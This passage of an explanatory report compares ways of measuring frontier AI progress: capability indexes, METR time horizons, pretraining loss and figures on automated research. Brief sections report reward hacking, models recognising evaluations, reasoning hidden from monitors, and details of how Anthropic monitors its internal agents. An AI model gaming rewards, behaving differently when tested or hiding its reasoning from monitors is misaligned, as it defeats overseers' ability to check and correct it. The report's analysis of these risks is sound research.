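A single capability score hides models' different strengths. In the paper's data, Claude models did better than their capability scores predict on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with four abilities, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for models, which wouldn't happen if difficulty were one quantity. Using a single number is a serious limit for warnings, because if a developer made a model much better at hacking and nothing else, its scores on most of the benchmarks in the index wouldn't change. The index can help to show who is ahead and how fast the field is moving, but detecting a particular danger requires a test designed for it.

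The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice, even though the split adds no new questions. A company that supplied many coding tests could push coding models up the ranking. Many of the scores in the paper come from outside sources that ran different models with different tools, so the index also has some of the elicitation problem.

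*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that benchmark scores may show that one model is better than another but not by how much, because a small step in score could reflect a very large gain in ability or almost none. The logistic formula defines distance only in terms of benchmark results. On a benchmark with slope 1, one more unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whatever the model's starting level. Nobody has shown that equal steps on the index correspond to equal gains in what a model can do in the world. Rankings are therefore safer than claims about pace, such as Epoch AI's claim that the index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024.

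### Why Anthropic's internal scores don't fit the public scale

Anthropic's version of the index uses mostly internal benchmarks and covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public dataset. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that the link between the internal and public results is sparse, because few models have been tested on both kinds of benchmark. The easy and hard tests were in the same situation before Model C arrived.

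Suppose three Claude models have taken both the public and internal tests, and luck on the public tests puts their scores 3 points too high. The fit then overestimates the difficulty of the internal tests by 3 points, because it estimates that difficulty from the three models' results. Every unreleased model that has taken only internal tests also scores 3 points too high, which is more than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. More shared models would reduce this error, but the two indexes still wouldn't measure the same thing, because Anthropic chose most of the tests in its own index.

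If all of Anthropic's scores are off by the same 3 points, the differences between its models don't change, so METR could use index scores to study the company's pace. But an outsider can't conclude from an internal score of, say, 160 that the company is 6 points ahead of Google. To allow that comparison, Anthropic would have to run rivals' public models on its internal tests, or its internal models on public tests, and publish the results.

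### METR's time horizon

METR sets each task's difficulty in advance by timing people on it, instead of inferring it from models' scores. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people are hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they get mostly the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less sensitive to one very slow person than an ordinary average is.

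To test a model, METR first tries out prompts and tools on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set and fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)).

This is the same curve as in Epoch AI's index, with difficulty measured as the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, if a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and the slope is 0.6, its chance of success is 65% on a one-hour task and 35% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is about the ratio METR found in real models.

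The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. The model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in that time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do two hours of an experienced employee's job.

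*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which METR published in March 2025, introduced the measure. The best models then, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and an early GPT-4's fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Reports should therefore state the version of the task set with each horizon, even when the same organisation did all the testing.

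The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their conversion formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 181 minutes, which lies between METR's old and new estimates.

### Why the strongest models are hard to measure

METR's estimates for 2026 rose quickly and remained very uncertain. Lee (2026) reports the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

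| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (revised) | January 2026 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (revised) | January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (revised) | March 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The upper ends are so high because METR needs tasks that a model fails to set them. If a model solves nearly every task, METR can estimate a minimum for its horizon but not how much longer it is. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. When METR added the Mythos estimate in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

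The interval for Opus 4.6 contains the whole interval for Mythos Preview, but the two models may still be distinguishable. METR's intervals mostly reflect how much the result might change with a different set of tasks, and both models attempted largely the same tasks. Comparing them task by task would cancel much of that uncertainty, but it requires the result on each task, not just the total.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had timed people on only five. It used estimates for the rest, so the longest time horizons depend partly on guesses. Models also improve faster than people expect. In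 Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an author who now works at METR reported in February that forecasts made on 14 January for the whole of 2026 already looked much too conservative for software engineering.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's 50% success rate is a low bar, and that models would have plenty of room to improve on its tasks if the bar were 80% or 95%. METR replies that the 80% trend looks much the same as the 50% one, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks. How much reliability matters depends on the danger. An attacker who can easily try again may need only one success, but a company that wants to leave its research to AI needs a success rate far above 50%.

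Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR accepts much of the point about realism. Its tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, rarely punish mistakes, and require no coordination with other agents. Models do worse on messier work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds internal data from OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. But staff choose which tasks to give the models, so these figures may reflect changes in staff habits as well as in the models' ability. The figures are evidence against using time horizons to forecast useful work, but they don't show that the models had stopped improving at METR's kind of task.

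In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's time horizon in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some of the new tasks test judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential growth continued on some kinds of work.

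This makes METR's assessment more accurate but harder for others to reproduce. Anyone can run an automatic check and get the same answer, but another company's staff might find an evaluation useful when METR's staff had rejected it. To compare developers on such tasks, the same people would have to grade every developer's models, preferably without knowing whose they were.

Another METR measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged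 from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

This measure is useful for comparing developers because it takes the computing budget into account, so a company can't improve its result by quietly spending more. It also has no maximum score, although gains get harder as the contest record improves. However, a developer could lengthen its model's horizon just by cutting its prices, and a single contest covers only a small part of AI research.

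### What must accompany a score

Readers couldn't compare Alder's 72% with Birch's 58% in the earlier example because each company published only a number. Suppose Alder now publishes a fuller report. It tested the internal version of its model from 3 March, at the highest reasoning setting, on version 1.1 of a shared set of 228 tasks. The score is the average of six attempts at each task. Each attempt could use up to 2 million tokens and a listed set of tools. A program graded the results, and reviewers threw out 3% of the successes as reward hacking. Alder searched its training data for the tasks and found none. The model scored 40%, with a 95% interval of 34% to 46%. Two public models from other companies scored 31% and 52% in the same setup.

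The two public models allow Birch to use the figure even if its own setup is different. Say Birch reports 63%, and the same two public models score 39% and 60% in its setup. Birch's conditions are evidently more generous, raising both public models' scores by about 0.34 on the logistic scale. Subtracting that amount from Birch's result on the same scale lowers it from 63% to 55%, which shrinks the gap between the companies from 23 points to 15. If the two public models' scores had moved by very different amounts, Birch would know that its setup helps some models more than others and that no simple correction would work.

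This works only while both companies can run the reference models. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated just 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

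## Pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress

Developers have long used pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting unseen text, to judge their own progress, but they rarely publish it. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models and proposed that the industry use the measure to set common limits on development. Microsoft soon published a figure for one of its models. On 4 December Anthropic published its own curve and raised several objections to such limits.

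### Calculating loss and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate the loss, the developer takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, works out −ln *p*, and averages the results over all *N* tokens of a test text:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N.

Suppose a test has three tokens, and a model gives the three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. The errors are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.03. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0.

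Perplexity expresses the same result differently:

perplexity = exp(loss).

A loss of 1.03 is a perplexity of 2.8, which means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Researchers often call the loss log-perplexity because it is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

Loss also measures compression. A token to which the model gave probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, so the better a model predicts a text, the less space the text needs. In his post for OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki therefore describes pretraining as training a compressor.

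### Why a small fall in loss can bring a new ability

Most tokens are easy to predict. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, much of its remaining error comes from tokens it can predict only by working something out, such as the result of a calculation or the line that fixes a bug. Suppose one token in 100 is of this kind, and a new model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, up from 5% for the old model. The loss falls by only ln 10 ÷ 100, or 0.023, although the new model solves half the problems that the old one almost always missed.

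The loss would fall by the same amount if the model became about 2% better at every token, and perhaps nobody would notice a new ability. Because the loss is an average, a developer can't tell from it whether the improvement was spread evenly across tokens or concentrated in some of them. The developer has to test the model to find out, and may not think of the right test.

Pachocki bases his case on the history of OpenAI's models. GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Both set records for perplexity on the datasets of their time. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

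That record shows that loss and ability improved together, but not how much of the improvement in ability came from the lower loss. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the models' sudden success in mathematics but points out that everything about the models was improving. The newer models had also benefited from better reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's figures and its proposal

OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. Pachocki chose this dataset because it is the one OpenAI relies on most to track pretraining. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes code a poor guide to their general ability.

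| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it 47% (both figures are geometric means). OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before that model began to solve them in quick succession. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research, with a rush of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. Better models would then find ways to lower the loss of the next ones, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

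He therefore proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and would then agree on the next limit. One milestone he suggests is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He also wants companies to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range before anyone uses them, partly because he expects such models to recognise tests more often.

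Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, especially step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss.

The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Even a perfect model couldn't predict every variable name a programmer chooses, so the loss has a floor above 0. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.93 would remove 15% of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third. Near the floor, the curve would flatten even if models were improving as fast as before, and a government could mistake this for a slowdown.

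### Comparing companies

Microsoft's reply is the clearest example so far of two companies reporting the same figure in the same way. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its pretrained model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test data and got a loss of 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said this was close to the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He called the numbers directly comparable because both companies use the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens.

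Such a test also avoids most of the elicitation problems that made Alder's and Birch's scores hard to compare. The model only has to predict a fixed text, so neither company can choose the prompts, the tools or the number of attempts. OpenAI may still have an advantage if it trains its models on other parts of the same codebase, because they will have learned its programmers' habits and Microsoft's model will not.

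Most companies use different tokenisers, and then losses aren't comparable even on the same text. A tokeniser that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer predictions to make, but each one covers more text and is usually harder. The remedy, which Suleyman also expects the industry to need, is to measure the loss per byte, a byte being roughly one character of ordinary English text or code. Dividing by ln 2, or 0.693, converts the loss from natural-logarithm units, called nats, into bits:

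bits per byte = loss in nats ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token).

When two companies use different tokenisers, the one with the lower loss per token can have the higher loss on the same text. Suppose one company reports a loss of 0.80 per token with a tokeniser that averages 4.0 bytes per token, and another reports 0.72 with 3.5 bytes per token. For a file of a million bytes, the first company's model processes 250,000 tokens, with a total loss of 200,000. The second company's model processes about 285,700 tokens, with a total loss of about 205,700.

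| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Tokens in the file | 250,000 | 285,714 |
| Total loss in nats | 200,000 | 205,714 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.297 |

The first company's model predicts the file better, so the ranking reverses. The companies need to measure bytes per token on the test text itself, because a tokeniser that is efficient on English may be inefficient on code.

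Bits per byte can't correct for differences in training data. A model trained mostly on code will predict code better than an equally able model trained mostly on books. This is a serious problem because better data has contributed much of the progress in pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's publicly known training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public datasets. In their small training runs, of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better models and methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Because the training data differed, they compared their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, and accepted noisier results.

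Several test texts would help, such as code, scientific papers and conversations in different languages. If one company's models were ahead on all of them, its choice of training data would be a less likely explanation for the lead. But Suleyman noted that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test data was a special case, and companies can't share a private text widely without risking that somebody trains on it.

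### The bend in OpenAI's curve

The pretraining loss in OpenAI's data has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the curve and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year after it. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. But he says that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

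The curve partly settles an older dispute about whether pretraining has stalled. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many planned AI laws assumed that bigger pretraining runs would bring the next advances, when growing evidence suggested that pretraining was "hitting a wall". OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But it fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare evidence from a closed company that pretraining still brings gains. Caputo's point about the laws still holds, because capabilities rose a great deal during the years when the loss barely moved.

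The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's suspicion, doubts it but thinks it possible, because OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out data.

A change of tokeniser is one possible source of error. GPT-4o used a newer tokeniser than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the newer one fits 5% more code into each token, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.861 in GPT-4's units, and the improvement on GPT-4 would be 0.049 instead of 0.006. Progress before 2026 would then look less flat and the later acceleration less extreme. This error can't explain why the loss fell so fast in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokeniser again.

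The test data could also distort the curve. If the data includes code written by OpenAI's models, newer models trained on similar code might predict it unusually well without being much more capable in general. OpenAI could address both concerns by publishing bits per byte for the same 13 models on a second, larger text that people wrote.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published a loss curve for the Claude models in return. Mowshowitz had expected Anthropic's curve to come later because he thought securities law might delay it. Loss falls over time at both companies. Developers use different test data and tokenisers, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves more safely than their levels.

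Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he objects to using it alone as a limit. His main evidence, which IT之家 reports in detail, comes from comparing losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
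| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002, a drop that would have taken about one month at OpenAI's old pace. Much of the gain in score came from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 and almost identical losses. The rise from o1 to o3 also appears on Epoch AI's public index, where they score 142.7 and 147.1, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests.

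GPT-4.5 is a more awkward case for a limit on loss because it had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Pachocki partly answers this by treating loss as a measure of what later training can draw out of a model, whether or not anyone has done so yet. On that view, GPT-4.5 had more potential than the model underneath o3, but OpenAI hadn't developed it as far. This is plausible, but loss doesn't show when a model's potential will be realized. GPT-4 had the potential for step-by-step reasoning in early 2023, but OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning models until September 2024.

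### Loss as a limit

Once a limit depends on loss, developers have a reason to manipulate their loss figures. Kaplan cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target. Companies normally want their loss to look low, but under a limit they would want it to look high. A company could, for example, leave most code out of pretraining and teach it in a later stage. If the rules measured loss on code at the end of pretraining, the model's loss would stay above the limit, but the model would still learn to program. Pachocki acknowledges that new methods can blur the boundaries between training stages.

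Honest companies would respond to the limit too. If they couldn't improve pretraining any further, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers worse for safety. When a task rewards the wrong thing, reinforcement learning can directly teach a model to chase the score or pursue goals its developer didn't intend. Kaplan points out that Anthropic's more heavily pretrained models have done better on its automated test for misaligned behaviour. Scores on this test, where lower is better, fall from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence that pretraining makes models safer, because, as he warns, the models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

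A pause in pretraining runs also wouldn't stop research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights Anthropic's concern that companies would use the time to find better training methods. They could then make a larger jump as soon as the limit was lifted, when monitoring might again be barely good enough for the previous generation of models.

These arguments are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose one. His limits would also use other measurements, and a capability threshold would have caught o3. Kaplan wants to combine capability tests after training with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, figures on how much AI speeds up research, and auditors based inside the companies. He also wants companies to wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. The two scientists mainly disagree about whether loss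 should ever be grounds for stopping a training run.

Kaplan concedes that a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor can read it. That is some reason to include pretraining in a limit meant to keep models monitorable, even though capability can rise a lot without more of it, as it did with o3. But adding a capability threshold wouldn't prevent false alarms such as GPT-4.5, and stopping a training run by mistake is expensive.

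### Loss as a reported indicator

If companies only have to report their loss, a false alarm leads to nothing more than extra testing, as with a compute threshold. Companies would also have less reason to manipulate the figure, although investors and rivals would still read it. A company's own series of loss figures is enough to show a change of pace at that company, as long as it keeps the same test text and corrects for any change of tokeniser.

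Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR analysts who measured the bend, welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish. She called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Mowshowitz also wants every frontier developer to publish. He thinks it's acceptable if figures from different companies can't be compared at first, because the trend within one family of models matters most.

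At the new pace, OpenAI's loss falls by about 0.04 a quarter, more than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 would take roughly five to six months, compared with about three years at the old pace. A government that had planned around the old pace would have lost most of its lead time, but quarterly figures would have shown the faster decline well before a model reached that range.

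Such a forecast doesn't identify the danger, because nobody knows what a model at 0.70 will be able to do. The only sensible response is to prepare a broad set of tests, including for abilities that earlier models lacked. Loss is useful here because it is available early. A developer can often predict it from smaller training runs and can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before months of reinforcement learning and safety testing. A government could therefore receive the forecast along with the notice of a large run, and the measured loss before the model is ready for use.

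The capability score comes later than the loss and reflects improvements that the loss doesn't measure. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's nearly flat loss and rapidly rising scores would have suggested advances in training after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had the opposite pattern, a clearly lower loss but a disappointing score, which should have raised the question of how much reinforcement learning could improve such a model.

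## Reporting on automated research, monitoring and safety work

Figures on research automation, the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems, describe how a company is building its next models. They can therefore show a change of pace before a new model exists, unlike loss and capability scores, which describe models already trained. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic lists automated research as a risk because it could amplify the others, which include cyberattacks and loss of control. If research speeds up, dangerous abilities arrive sooner, including ones nobody has thought to test for. Safety research may speed up too, but OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it cannot assume safety will keep pace.

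Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says it has reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor unaided. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Both companies also published data in September 2026 on how much of their research was being done by AI.

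### Anthropic's three measurements

Anthropic's first measurement is a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. It is based on a scale from Epoch AI, which divided a frontier developer's work into six categories and more than sixty tasks and rated each task from 0 to 5. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" and a person only supervises. At level 5, no person is involved.

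Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic rated its own work from internal records, including Slack messages. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. So nearly two thirds of the work was at level 3. If much of that is close to level 4, a small improvement in Claude could sharply raise the share it leads. Readers would be less likely to misread such a jump if Anthropic published the share at every level.

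The index also depends on what counts as a piece of work. Suppose a company's staff lead 100 projects in February. In August they still lead 100, and AI leads another 35 that nobody would have thought worth doing before. AI now leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26%, without taking over any of the original ones. Weighting each project by its importance would give a lower figure, but somebody would have to judge importance.

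The second measurement concerns oversight of the roughly 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Infobae lists its three parts: coverage, the share of agents' actions that a monitor checks; latency, the delay before the check; and escalation rate, how often a case goes further for review. Anthropic reported 100% coverage, with an online monitor checking each action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000.

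A separate offline monitor examines what agents have already done. It flags one or two transcripts (records of an agent's work) in every 1,000, or roughly 100,000 a week, for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person. These figures imply that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that about one in every 1 to 2 million reaches a person.

The 6% figure for safety's share of research computing in one week of July comes from the third measurement. Safety's share of the AI-driven part of the research was about 12%.

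### OpenAI's data on research acceleration

OpenAI adds up the hours that all its agents run, including those launched by other agents, and counts every eight hours as one agent-workday. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of agents running, often in parallel, not three days' worth of research. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a serious bug.

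OpenAI also reported that in mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices it charges customers. In a November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, the figure for October was $2,400, and $23,000 for researchers at the 90th percentile. Agent runtime had by then reached 5.7 workdays per researcher, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Median spending therefore roughly quadrupled between the two reports, while runtime less than doubled. Researchers may have moved to more expensive models, or agents may now do more per hour. The comparison is rough, because runtime is an average and spending is a median. A government that received only the spending figures would see much faster growth than one that received only the runtime figures.

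The most informative figures are on how often agents succeeded. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. From March to October, the share of tasks agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In the September data, which counted tasks completed with help as successes, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

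These rates depend on which tasks researchers delegate, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose agents complete 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 50%. Better agents then complete 90% and 30%, and researchers respond by delegating four hard tasks for every easy one. The overall rate falls to 42%, although the agents have improved at both kinds. Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this problem, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

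Some of OpenAI's evidence is indirect but harder to distort in this way. Researchers now post fewer questions in a main internal technical support channel, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. But high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's post-training and safety specialists credited people with all the main ideas behind its recent Astra models, though one pretraining researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas.

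### Which figures can be set side by side

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part in research | Share of all research work that AI leads: 26% | Share of delegated tasks that agents complete alone: 46% at two to four hours | No. An agent can succeed at every task it gets and still do little of the research |
| Agent activity | About 30,000 agents at once on one platform | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Yes, with staff numbers and a shared definition of "running" |
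| Kinds of work | Epoch AI's scale, applied to work records | Epoch AI's task list, applied to agents' output | Nearly. Both could rate the same tasks |
| Human involvement | Cases that monitors send to people | Tasks in which people had to steer the agent | No. The first concerns misbehaviour, the second mostly competence |
| Safety effort | 6% of research compute in one week | 77% more staff time from January to September | No. One is a share of compute, the other is growth in labour |

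The figures on agent activity show how much a conversion can depend on missing details. If the 30,000 agents in Anthropic's count ran around the clock, they would work 720,000 hours a day, or 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays. With a hypothetical research staff of 3,000, that would be 30 agent-workdays per person, about ten times OpenAI's figure for the same month. But the gap would shrink if Anthropic's count included agents that were waiting for instructions. The two companies would also have to agree on who counts as a researcher, since OpenAI includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

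Epoch AI's task list is the best available basis for a comparison because both companies already use it. If each published an automation level for every task on the list, outsiders could see, for example, that both had automated the monitoring of training runs but only one had automated experiment design. The companies would still need to use the same standard of evidence for each level. Anthropic thinks other developers could publish comparable figures, but acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The same risk applies to OpenAI's classifier. People at both companies could regrade a random sample and publish how often they agreed with the AI.

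Google's figures vary widely depending on how the measure is worded. AI writes more than 75% of the code at Google DeepMind, but in September only 11.9% of code changes involved very little human input, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*. Of the two, the 11.9% is closer in meaning to Anthropic's 26%, although it covers only code.

Google has also published success rates by task length for a single period, in much the same form as OpenAI's. From these charts, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. This is the closest anyone has come so far to comparing two developers on real research work, but it is a weak basis for ranking them because each company's staff chose the tasks. Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools, so the result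 depends partly on how an analyst treats failures.

### Why faster tasks don't mean equally fast progress

Suppose a share *f* of research work becomes *s* times faster, and the rest stays the same. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s).

If coding takes half of the working time and becomes 8 times faster, the work as a whole becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8, times faster. Coding then takes only 11% of the remaining time, so further improvements in coding add little. Even if coding took no time, the whole would be only 2 times faster. OpenAI describes the same effect in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of people's effort.

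An eightfold increase in code output is realistic. Anthropic reported one among its engineers in *When AI builds itself*, but warned that it almost certainly overstated their gain in productivity.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they may not. If writing an experiment takes almost no time, a team can try ten ideas instead of taking a week to decide which one is best, and may gain more than the formula predicts. But ten experiments need more compute than one. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown, so not all of the increase came from agents.

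OpenAI's own figures suggest that its use of agents has grown much more than its pace of progress. Agent runtime per researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. The two rates cover different models and periods, and research done by agents this autumn may not have reached a finished model yet. Even so, the rise in runtime would be a very misleading measure of progress.

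Researchers disagree about how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the fourfold uplift it observed, making staff about 40 times faster. The post's author guesses that 5 times would be enough. By that estimate, a fourfold gain would already bring a company close to doubling its pace, so the author doubts that the gain was really fourfold. By Anthropic's estimate, the same gain would matter much less. A government that has only productivity figures would have to take a side in this dispute, so it also needs measurements of progress itself.

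### Staff surveys as evidence

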